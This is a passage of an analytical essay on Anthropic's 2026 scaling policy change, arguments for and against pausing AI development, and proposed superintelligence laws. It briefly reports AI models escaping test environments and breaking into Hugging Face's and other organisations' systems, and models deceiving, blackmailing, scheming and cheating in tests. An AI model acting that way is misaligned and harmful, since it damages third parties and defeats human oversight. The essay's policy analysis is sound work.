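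### Did Anthropic drop the promise because it was about to bind?

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old rule as a "binary trigger" that Anthropic had replaced with more flexible responses. Critics suspect that Anthropic kept the rule only until it was about to become burdensome.

The timing gives them some support. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But it added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. In the announcement of version 3.0, it said that it was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher levels.

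Crossing that threshold would not have forced a pause by itself. The policy required Anthropic to identify the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them, and the company was already publishing a report on sabotage risks for Opus 4.6. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, had not yet happened. A more accurate criticism is that Anthropic withdrew the promise because it expected the promise to constrain it later.

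The fullest defence came from Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who had pushed for the change for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which gives his own views and not the company's, he expected some readers to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not give in to the Sirens. Karnofsky argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have believed Anthropic was committed to pausing on its own, and wrote that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

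The nearest thing to such a warning in the 2023 text is the emergency clause about rogue states, which is much narrower than what Karnofsky describes. He may have had later versions in mind. People also had reasons other than misreading the document to think the promise was binding. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast.

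Karnofsky also thought the old commitments distorted the company's incentives. If finding that a model has crossed a threshold would set a company back by months, its staff have a reason to find that it hasn't. The new policy has the same flaw, since Anthropic can avoid a delay by finding that its lead is not "significant" or that its model is not "highly capable".

There is a good case for withdrawing a promise that a company does not intend to keep. Legislators who believe a laboratory will stop itself have less reason to make it stop, and an employee may join because of a safeguard that will not be there. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing in advance that it would not keep its promises, but says it still broke promises people had relied on. He thinks this will make it harder to trust Anthropic in future,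 and harder for laboratories and governments to coordinate.

Mowshowitz is right that being honest about the change does not undo the fact that people had relied on the policy. Some critics never had. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post, wrote that he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy, and asked people to note that he had been right to call it empty. A commenter on LessWrong asked where he had called it empty beforehand.

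The policy did produce real safeguards at level 3. To comply with it, Anthropic built increasingly accurate filters for dangerous content. Anthropic also credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic says it could put the level 3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, and the pause clause mattered most for safeguards for which that was not possible.

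## Why does Anthropic reject stopping alone, and do its reasons hold?

Anthropic and Dario Amodei have given four reasons for not stopping. They expect rivals to carry on and take the lead, they fear that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, they don't want to delay AI's benefits, and they believe that safe AI is possible. The worry about rivals is a good reason for Anthropic not to stop alone for a long time, but a much weaker reason not to try a short pause that ends if nobody follows. The other three are weak reasons against a pause by one company, and the belief that safe AI is possible isn't really an argument against any temporary pause.

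### The four reasons

Anthropic stated its worry about rivals most bluntly in its June 2026 post, warning that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*, 2026). Anthropic was explaining why a party to a joint pause might cheat, but the point applies even more strongly when one company stops alone, because its rivals can carry on openly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, thinks the company is hiding behind the "least cautious actors" so that it can rush ahead. He may be right about the motive, but that wouldn't make the argument wrong.

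Losing the lead matters to Amodei because of his "Race to the Top", the idea that rivals copy a responsible company's practices. In November 2026 he described how this works in recruiting. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds in a footnote that this still works for a company that isn't in the lead, only less powerfully, so by his own account Anthropic would keep some influence if it fell behind.

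Amodei gives fear of authoritarian states as his first reason in the November passage where he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, best explains why he thinks the stakes are so high. He asked readers to imagine 50 million people appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate and working ten times as fast as everyone else. A dictator who controlled this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might gain decisive power over the world. Amodei also named a rogue company as a possible culprit.

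Amodei also has a personal reason to care about AI's benefits. He started out as a biologist, hoping to find better treatments for diseases that had affected him and his family. He moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up that work. He expects AI to bring enormous gains in medicine, science and poverty reduction, and a delay would postpone them.

In the January essay, Amodei defends his belief that safe AI is possible against the pessimists' main argument. They argue that developers train a model on a huge variety of tasks, and because gaining power helps with most of them, the model learns to seek power in general. Once it is capable enough, they say, it seeks power at humanity's expense. Amodei finds this plausible but says its supporters mistake it for a proof. He objects that it assumes a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. He writes that Anthropic's researchers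 have instead found that a model picks up a wide range of humanlike characters from the text it learns from, and that later training mostly selects among them.

He accepts a more modest version of the pessimists' case, in which models are unpredictable and some of their strange behaviour will be persistent and destructive. For example, a model might conclude that humanity deserves to die because people eat animals, or that it is playing a video game in which it has to eliminate all the other players. He thinks that disaster is neither inevitable nor probable "from first principles", but that the risk is real. If people act decisively and carefully, he writes, "I would even say our odds are good".

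This is a fair reply to anyone who claims to have proved that advanced AI will kill everyone. But Amodei's arguments mostly support the claim that disaster isn't certain. They give much less support to his stronger claim, made in November, that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this stronger claim without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones, but he doubts that running a company well will be enough for much more capable systems.

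### Which kind of pause does each reason count against?

The fear of rivals and the fear of authoritarian states both depend on someone else continuing to develop AI. If every relevant developer stopped and could prove it, both would disappear. The benefits of AI and the possibility of building it safely would remain, so those are the reasons that could count against a worldwide pause.

People often confuse pausing alone with pausing together. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a comic dialogue by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, a supporter proposes that the United States and China pause together, and his opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead. The supporter also points out that both countries could keep running the AI systems people already use, since they would only be slowing the training of new ones.

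Amodei's sentence has a similar problem. "Infeasible" can't describe a pause by Anthropic alone, because the company said in June that one laboratory could pause immediately. It could well describe a worldwide pause, but the sentence doesn't mention the obvious reason, which is the difficulty of reaching and checking an agreement. His stated reasons are mostly about whether a pause would be desirable. Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, a weekly newsletter from November, advises asking first whether you would ideally want to pause, and only then how to do it. If Amodei answered in that order, readers would know whether he objects to a worldwide pause or only doubts that anyone can arrange one.

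The argument that a pause would delay AI's benefits works only against a joint pause. If OpenAI and Google carried on, as Anthropic worries they would, patients waiting for a new drug would get it at about the same time whether or not Anthropic stopped. Anthropic can't easily argue both that stopping alone would change nothing because others would continue, and that it would deprive the world of major benefits. It could say that its own models are better or safer for some purposes, but then the world would lose only the difference between Anthropic's models and everyone else's.

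The benefits of AI do count against a joint pause. If AI would cure diseases as quickly as Amodei hopes, each year of delay would mean more deaths from diseases it could have cured. Those deaths would add up as the pause went on, so they are a strong objection to a halt that lasts for decades and a fairly weak one to a halt of six months.

The possibility of safe AI is a good objection to banning advanced AI forever but not to a pause, because people who want a pause usually want the time to make AI safe. Amodei now says that developers need to slow down at this "most treacherous stretch", so he already agrees that more time would improve the odds of making AI safe. He and the people who want a pause still disagree about how much time to take and who else has to take it.

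### How long could a leader stop before rivals overtook it?

Amodei says US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a company with a six-month lead stops completely and its rival keeps working at the leader's old speed, the rival catches up in six months, or in twelve if the leader only slows to half speed.

Stopping might also slow the rivals down a little, because they would have nothing new to copy. Followers learn from the leader's published research, and some train their models on the output of better ones. The table shows how many months the rival would take to catch up, with "a few months" counted as three.

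| Lead at the start | Leader stops, rival keeps its speed | Leader slows to half speed | Leader stops, rival drops to three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (another US company) | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 months (Chinese developers, low figure) | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| 12 months (Chinese developers, high figure) | 12 | 24 | 16 |

Anthropic's lead may have been shorter than three months. When the company went public in November 2026, Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and trailed it by only three points on Artificial Analysis's index. Test scores are a rough guide to what a company has developed internally, but on these figures OpenAI could have taken the lead almost at once if Anthropic had stopped completely.

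Anthropic is right that it would lose its position quickly, but this also weakens the argument about authoritarian states. If Anthropic stopped for a year and Chinese developers overtook it, OpenAI and Google would have continued, so American companies would still be ahead of Chinese ones, probably by about as much as before. Anthropic's customers and many of its researchers might move to those companies. China would gain the lead only if the other American companies stopped too. The fear of authoritarian states is therefore a reason for the United States not to stop alone, but hardly a reason for Anthropic not to.

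The strongest reason to be wary of an early unilateral pause is that a company can use up its lead only once. If it stops now, it won't have those months later, when its models will be more dangerous and also more useful to safety researchers. Amodei's 2023 case against pausing followed the same logic, but the argument is less persuasive now. In January, he wrote that AI might be only one or two years away from building its next generation by itself, so the time to use the lead can't be very far off. A company that is level with its nearest rival also has very little lead to save.

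### Irving's limited pause

The case for stopping alone changes if the pause is short and the company can end it. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (3 November 2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving described a version that he thinks a frontier company could reasonably adopt. The company would announce that it had stopped all its frontier training runs, and perhaps also its smaller experiments on making models more capable. It would fire no one, and the people who did that work would move to alignment research or to improving products. If others didn't pause in response, the company would start training again.

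Irving thinks the company should define the pause for itself, because a definition that suits every laboratory would be hard to negotiate. One company can define a pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which would disrupt the rest of its work less. The company would then offer to work with other companies and governments on a stricter, shared definition.

This addresses much of the worry about rivals. Anthropic would lose only the months it spent finding out whether anyone followed, and the alignment research done in those months would still be useful. It would also still earn revenue from its existing models.

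Whether such a trial is worth it depends on how likely it is to work. Suppose, for illustration, that the trial lasts two months. If it succeeds, all the leading companies stop for a year. If it fails, Anthropic falls two months behind. Let *p* be the chance of success, and assume that a month of joint pause does as much good as falling a month behind does harm. The trial is worth it when 12*p* > 2(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above one in seven. If falling a month behind does three times as much harm as a month of joint pause does good, *p* has to be above one in three. If *p* is only 3%, then even when the harm and good are equal, the trial shouldn't last more than about 11 days.

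Nobody knows the value of *p*. Amodei ought to think it is higher than most people do, because Irving's plan relies on the same mechanism as the Race to the Top. If rivals almost always take an interest in a practice once recruits start asking about it, they might take an interest in pausing too. But most responsible practices burden a company much less than stopping its training runs, and a rival that hears Anthropic will resume in two months can just wait. Still, a short pause is easy to match, and a rival that refused would have to explain why to its own staff.

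Irving also disagrees with people who think it is easier to get companies to promise a conditional pause, in which each stops if the others do. To keep that promise, a company has to decide whether its rivals have really stopped. The evidence will be ambiguous, and he writes that companies don't tend to act on ambiguous evidence. His own plan has the same difficulty, because before resuming, the company has to judge whether anyone has followed. But under his plan the company stays paused while it decides, whereas under a conditional pause it keeps training.

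The six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November is about as long as a trial of this kind might be. But it covers only one training run, and Amodei tied the restart to the company's progress on safety rather than to what its rivals do, so it won't reveal much about whether others would follow a real pause.

### Alexander's case against demanding that companies stop

Irving was answering Scott Alexander's post "Against SURA". Alexander coined the abbreviation, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", for the view that companies worried about AI safety have a duty to stop whether or not the race continues without them, that their worried employees should quit, and that worried countries should restrict AI even if others don't. According to Irving, Alexander admits deep in the post that this is a weak version of the case for pausing, and a pause that ends when nobody follows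 is clearly not SURA.

Alexander wants a worldwide pause too. Mowshowitz, in a reply on 2 November, says Alexander calls this Plan A and thinks it is the best option but probably won't happen. Everything else is Plan C, and Alexander expects a large share of the good outcomes to come from it. In Plan C, the companies that take alignment seriously stay ahead of the others, then pause together when AI is about to become really dangerous. They put all their effort into making one system safe and release it at the last moment before the others catch up.

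On this view, persuading the careful companies to stop now would do harm, because if Plan A then failed, the careless companies would be ahead and there would be nobody to carry out Plan C. Alexander therefore thinks people should campaign for a worldwide pause while keeping the careful companies in the race.

This is the best general argument against a long unilateral pause, but it depends heavily on how good Plan C is. Alexander put the chance that a really good version would work at over 90%. As Mowshowitz quotes him, he puts the overall risk of AI catastrophe at 25% and thinks a very good plan should cut it by slightly more than half. He got the 90% by adjusting a general guess rather than working through the plan's steps. Oliver Habryka, arguing with him, found it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment alone with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

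Amodei's figures make this problem worse. American models usually lead Chinese ones by six to twelve months, so the careful companies would have that long only if every leading American company joined the pause at the end. If even one American rival refused, they would have a few months. Getting all the American companies to agree to stop at the most competitive moment doesn't seem much easier than getting them to agree earlier.

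It's also unclear whether Anthropic is following Plan C. In November Amodei denied that the Race to the Top is a rush to finish a safe system before someone else finishes a dangerous one, which sounds like a rejection of Plan C. But he conceded that being ahead speeds up the field, and Mowshowitz takes this to mean that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence and making others race too. Alexander's defence may fit the critics' account of what Anthropic is doing better than it fits Amodei's.

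Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that people should prepare for Plan A to fail, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also agrees that Plan C would suffer if every careful company and employee stopped, but he thinks this has little bearing on smaller steps. A few resignations or some public pressure on one company could help both plans, because they draw attention to the danger and encourage the companies to be more careful.

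Mowshowitz also objects on moral grounds. He argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that "someone else will do it" isn't good enough. This puts the burden of proof on Anthropic. Alexander would answer that Anthropic can meet it if its presence makes a catastrophe less likely. The two mostly disagree about how sure anyone can be that it does.

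Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raised another objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Under Plan C, the good developers would accelerate to stay ahead of the bad ones. Most developers think they are the good ones, so if everyone followed this rule, most would accelerate. Buterin argued that in practice Plan C amounts to a crude nationalist race, even though Alexander's reasons for it are much more careful. He claimed only medium confidence in this.

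Alexander replied that he wants a mutual pause first, and then a pause among the careful companies, but that if bargaining fails, the better side shouldn't simply surrender. He compared such a surrender to asking Ukraine to give up in a war, or asking one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Ben Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quoted this reply and offered different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too. His point is that a group that copies a dangerous plan to get there first is also dangerous.

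Which comparison fits better depends on whether superintelligent AI would be dangerous even in good hands. Ukraine's army doesn't threaten to destroy Ukraine, but a superintelligent AI might kill everyone no matter who builds it, so Pace's comparison is closer on that point. It fits less well in another way, because the government in his comparison can arrest both groups, and no authority can yet stop every AI developer in the world.

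### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Alexander's argument also covers employees who quit. Anthropic had a prominent case in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over the risk of human extinction. He estimated that risk at above 10%, but reports differ on the period. The Indian Express gave the period as within a decade. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*, which describes an Anthropic engineer without naming him, gave it as by the end of this decade, less than half as long. Coxon later pledged to donate his equity, according to Mowshowitz, and this makes his warning hard to dismiss as self-interested.

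His departure seems to have had some effect. *The Curve Bends You*, Mowshowitz's report on an AI conference that autumn, lists it among the events that alarmed laboratory employees and got the companies to speak up. Another was the incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody can separate the resignation's effect from the attack's, and Mowshowitz already believed that quitting works. Still, his report is some evidence that people who leave can achieve something.

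Coxon and Alexander seem to disagree more about whether Anthropic's work makes a catastrophe more or less likely than about the size of the risk. Alexander's 25% is well above the 10% that Coxon gave as a minimum, yet Alexander wants careful people to stay at the careful companies.

### What would make Anthropic stop?

After saying that he believes safe AI is possible, Amodei added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He made no exception for rivals or for China. If he means it, Anthropic would in some circumstances stop alone and let others take the lead, so the worry about rivals can't be decisive in every case.

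However, "possible" is a very low bar, since building AI safely would still be possible if the chance of success were 10%. Amodei presumably means that Anthropic can do it with an acceptable level of risk, but he doesn't say in the passage what level that is.

It's also hard to see what evidence would change Amodei's mind. Abstract arguments probably wouldn't, because he wrote in January that people who don't build AI systems every day badly overrate their ability to predict them. Bad behaviour in tests hasn't changed it either. The January essay lists deception, blackmail, scheming and cheating among the things models had already done, and he concluded from them that AI is hard to control, not that nobody can build it safely. After the Hugging Face incident, he called for slower progress. He also warned in January that a dangerous tendency could arise in training and never show up in testing,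 so good test results wouldn't settle the matter.

More convincing evidence might be a series of models whose dangerous aims no method could detect, or models that became harder to control with each generation despite much more safety work. Even then, Amodei could say that researchers had not yet found the right method. A catastrophe would be harder to explain away, but that evidence would come too late to prevent the harm.

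In January, Amodei wrote that much stronger government action should wait for "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger" than existed at the time, and for enough detail about the danger to write rules that might address it. He had good reasons, since laws can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the risks and may be right. Those reasons don't apply in the same way to a company that chooses to stop. Amodei called voluntary measures "a no-brainer" in the same essay, although he probably had less drastic ones than stopping in mind.

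Anthropic could make the promise much more useful by naming in advance some results that would lead it to pause. For example, one team could train a hidden aim into a test model and another team could try to find it. Anthropic could say that it would stop training more capable models if the second team failed more than a certain share of the time, and wouldn't resume until the team did better. Such failures would show that Anthropic couldn't currently tell a safe model from a dangerous one, which is a good enough reason to wait even if it doesn't prove that safe AI is impossible.

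For now, Anthropic would judge for itself whether it can build AI safely. The "we" in Amodei's promise presumably means the company's leaders, and since the listing its co-founders have had an enormous amount of money at stake in that judgment. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the directors, might take a more detached view. Embedded evaluators could give the board unwelcome evidence, but Amodei's promise gives them no say in the decision. The Tribune asks how companies would select these evaluators, and argues that businesses that profit from AI shouldn't be the only ones deciding how much risk society accepts. That objection is especially strong here, because outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic still believes it can build AI safely or just hasn't reconsidered the question recently.

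## How did Anthropic respond to the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence?

Anthropic does not appear to have responded publicly to the Statement on Superintelligence or taken a position on the 2026 bill that would make a similar ban US law. It has instead called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models, with government power to block their release. The closest thing to a response is the November 2026 passage in which Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development. He wrote it thirteen months after the statement was published and did not mention the statement or the bill in it.

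### One sentence with two conditions

The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. In a short introduction, the Future of Life Institute welcomed AI tools that could improve health and prosperity, and objected only to the race to build superintelligence within a decade. It wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures opposed that race. Because the institute was not drafting a law, it set no limit on training, named no enforcer and did not explain how to measure scientific consensus or public support.

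The signatories were an unusually mixed group. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's press release, now dated March 2026 on its website, listed Bengio and Russell, who had both signed the 2023 letter, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. It also listed Steve Bannon, once an adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Others included a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, an adviser to the Pope on AI, five Nobel laureates, and Prince Harry and Meghan. An early count on the institute's page for the statement was 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Another page on the site, from March 2026 or later, shows 134,015 beside the statement's title, apparently a later total.

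The institute released a poll of Americans at the same time. In it, 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, inferred from the second figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That goes too far, because people who don't support the status quo don't necessarily oppose superintelligence, and some presumably had no opinion. The 64% figure is better evidence that superintelligence lacked the public support the statement requires.

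The prohibition differs from a fixed-length pause mainly in what happens if researchers make no progress. The 2023 letter would have let companies resume training after six months even if they had learned nothing, whereas the prohibition would remain in force. But the 2025 statement is milder in scope. It would prohibit only superintelligence, which nobody has built, while the letter would have stopped the largest training runs immediately. A company could support the statement and still train a better model next month, provided it had good reason to think the model would fall short of superintelligence.

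Russell said that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That fairly describes the first condition, since regulators already require companies to show that drugs are safe before selling them. It doesn't fit the second, which requires public support in addition to safety. The statement he signed also uses the word "prohibition".

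### What Anthropic's leaders have said

On the day of the launch, O'Brien (2025) reported for the Associated Press that the statement was aimed at "tech giants like Google, OpenAI and Meta". The institute's press release names no signatories from Anthropic, but some employees could be among the many thousands of others who signed. Neither Amodei nor his co-founder Jack Clark seems to have commented on the statement. Nothing on record explains their silence, and it doesn't show that they refused to sign.

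The Future of Life Institute responded to Anthropic's June 2026 post on recursive self-improvement. In its *Statement* (2026), the institute warned of "a runaway to superintelligence" and recalled that nobody had heeded its 2023 letter. In a September radio interview, Clark asked for common safety standards and outside scrutiny, according to KMUW's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026). He said that the threat to the world had not yet arrived, but that recent "warning shots" had opened a window to act. Senator Bernie Sanders had announced his bill to ban superintelligence twelve days earlier, but KMUW reports no view from Clark on a ban.

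### What Amodei wants the law to do

Amodei set out his alternative in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He explains that Anthropic had until then mostly limited itself to measures that would give governments better information or keep their options open. In 2025 it supported laws in California and New York that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. He thought stricter rules written before the risks were clear would probably target the wrong things. He changed his mind after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed how much damage a frontier model could do to computer security.

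Amodei now wants rules like those the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration sets for aircraft safety. A qualified third party would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a model's release if the risks were unacceptable. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report safety incidents promptly. This was also company policy, since Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay and promised to spend substantial sums promoting it. A Reuters report in the Miami Herald also attributes the call for independent safety tests to a company statement.

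The first difference between Amodei's June proposal and the prohibition is that the proposal covers release rather than development. A company would break the prohibition by building a superintelligent model, even if it kept the model in the laboratory. Under the proposal, it could train the same model and use it for its own research, as long as it followed the rules on testing, security and incident reports.

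The statement and Amodei's essay also differ on who bears the burden of proof. Under the statement, superintelligence would be prohibited until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely. One sentence in Amodei's essay would block models that fail to meet "high standards of safety", which puts the burden on the developer. But his detailed list lets the government act only after it has determined, with help from outside testers, that the risks are unacceptable. The difference matters most when nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous. In that case, the prohibition would stay in force, but the company could probably go ahead under Amodei's detailed list.

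The third difference is public consent, which Amodei doesn't require. He calls public concern about AI "democratic accountability working as it should", and elected politicians would have to pass his law, so voters would have some indirect influence. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, complains in the press release that AI developers have never asked humanity "if this is OK". Amodei could reply that nobody holds a referendum on a new aircraft, but Aguirre's complaint is stronger for superintelligent AI because people can choose not to fly, while nobody could opt out of a world with superintelligence.

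Amodei wrote that the most powerful systems may soon look less like aeroplanes and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", a threat to humanity as a whole, and that "more aggressive regulatory measures" might then be necessary. He didn't say whether those measures could include a ban, and he advised against acting ahead of the evidence.

That advice is hard to reconcile with the rest of his essay. He writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI could become a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two if current trends continue. On those timelines, a law for the more dangerous stage would arrive too late unless someone started on it now. Amodei partly answers this by calling for foundations that would let governments respond faster next time, but testing agencies wouldn't help much if legislators still had to agree on what to forbid.

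He also wants democracies to stay ahead in building powerful AI. He compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing a modern army. The AI he has in mind would probably count as superintelligence under the institute's definition, or come close. So unless both conditions were met very soon, the prohibition would forbid something he thinks democracies must build first. The statement doesn't address this worry, because it doesn't specify which countries would have to join.

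### Anthropic's own draft bill

In October 2026 Anthropic turned part of its proposal into a draft bill and sent it to a few congressional offices. A company spokesperson said the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. The power would apply to imminent threats of mass casualties or severe economic harm.

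In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defending the draft bill. Cimino said that the Commerce Department would ask a federal court to block a model, relying on an independent evaluator's assessment. The government would bear the burden of proving to a judge that the model was dangerous and its safeguards insufficient. Cimino also said that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about slowing development were too new to put into legal language.

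The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic had said in June that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law. Cimino replied that the company still held that view and would revise the wording, but Mowshowitz thought the draft was far too weak to justify overriding the states.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI at first called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act. By the end of November he was much harsher. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that Anthropic's lobbying was consistent with wanting as little democratic oversight as possible, and that the draft was the only federal bill the company had supported. He promised to change his mind if Anthropic backed a strong bill.

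Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The act isn't a ban, but it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Anthropic's draft, by contrast, was about blocking deployment.

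### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Could Face 20 Years In Jail*. He and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it in the Senate and the House three weeks later. The bill combines a permanent prohibition with a temporary pause.

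Sanders and Casar narrowed their proposed ban before introducing the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their first summary, described a ban on AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which might have covered models already on sale. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the introduced version requires AI to surpass humans across most fields. It also covers any system able to destroy or disempower humanity, however limited its other abilities. Meeting the Future of Life Institute's two conditions would not lift this ban, because only Congress could repeal it.

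The pause would apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit in the draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these models, or deploy unreleased ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had hired its staff and written safety rules. The literal wording could stop a developer from retraining a model to remove a dangerous behaviour. That would be a serious flaw in a safety law, so the sponsors should add an exception for such retraining if they haven't already.

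Casar said the bill also bans "AI building AI", according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. That ban might cover Anthropic's use of Claude to write its own code. The company would need a federal charter and could lose it for breaking the law. Executives could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders said he modelled this penalty on the laws against developing nuclear weapons.

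Anthropic had not commented on the bill when NDTV Profit reported on it in early September, and no later position seems to be on record. Amodei's November remark clearly counts against the bill's pause, but less clearly against its permanent ban, because a country could outlaw superintelligence and continue to develop weaker AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who support the bill, one of whom stressed that he wasn't speaking for his employer.

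The bill had little chance in the 2026 Republican Congress, but the Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, wants the pause and the ban at the top of her party's agenda from the first day. But the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, and President Trump, who has called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax", could veto it. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and about 290 representatives, so many Republicans would have to vote to override. Anthropic may still have to take a position, since Democrats could now bring the bill to a vote.

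### Do tests before release come too late?

People who want a prohibition have a good objection to Amodei's June proposal. By the time a model is ready for release, somebody could have stolen it, it could have escaped, or it could have helped to build a more dangerous successor. The signatories quoted in the institute's press release don't put it this way, but Bengio comes close when he says that to advance safely towards superintelligence, scientists must work out how to design AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people".

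The incidents of 2026 support the objection. OpenAI's models were still being tested when they broke out and attacked Hugging Face. Claude models also got into the real systems of three organisations from external test environments, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The power to block a release would not have prevented these incidents, because the harm happened during testing. A law that requires more tests would therefore also need to require secure places to run them.

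Anthropic's June proposal dealt with part of the problem by including protection against theft and tests for loss of control. Amodei went further in November by calling for compulsory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally. In doing so, he accepted the main point of the objection, that the law has to apply before release.

It doesn't answer critics who doubt that anyone can do the assessments. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued the same day that scientists and regulators cannot reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They fear that companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". Anthropic's experience gives them some support. The company had trouble judging Claude Opus 4.6 against its threshold for automating AI research even after building the model, and an assessment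 before training would have to judge one that doesn't exist yet.

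## Would Anthropic stop if its rivals also stopped?

Anthropic expects that it would stop, but it hasn't promised to. Its clearest statement, a single sentence in the 4 June 2026 post *When AI builds itself*, applies only if the world has verification systems that don't exist yet.

Protesters had already been pressing the company. One went on hunger strike outside its San Francisco office in September 2025, and the "Stop the AI Race" protests followed in 2026. A conditional pause should be much easier for Anthropic to accept than stopping alone, because rivals that have also stopped can't take the lead.

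Amodei used to reject pausing outright. In about 2024 he called it the "most extreme" version of an "extreme position", and "the opposite" of Anthropic's policy, according to *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* by ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence. In January 2026, five months before the June post, he talked about slowing down together when he appeared beside Demis Hassabis at Davos, but saw competition with China as the obstacle.

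### What did Anthropic say it would do?

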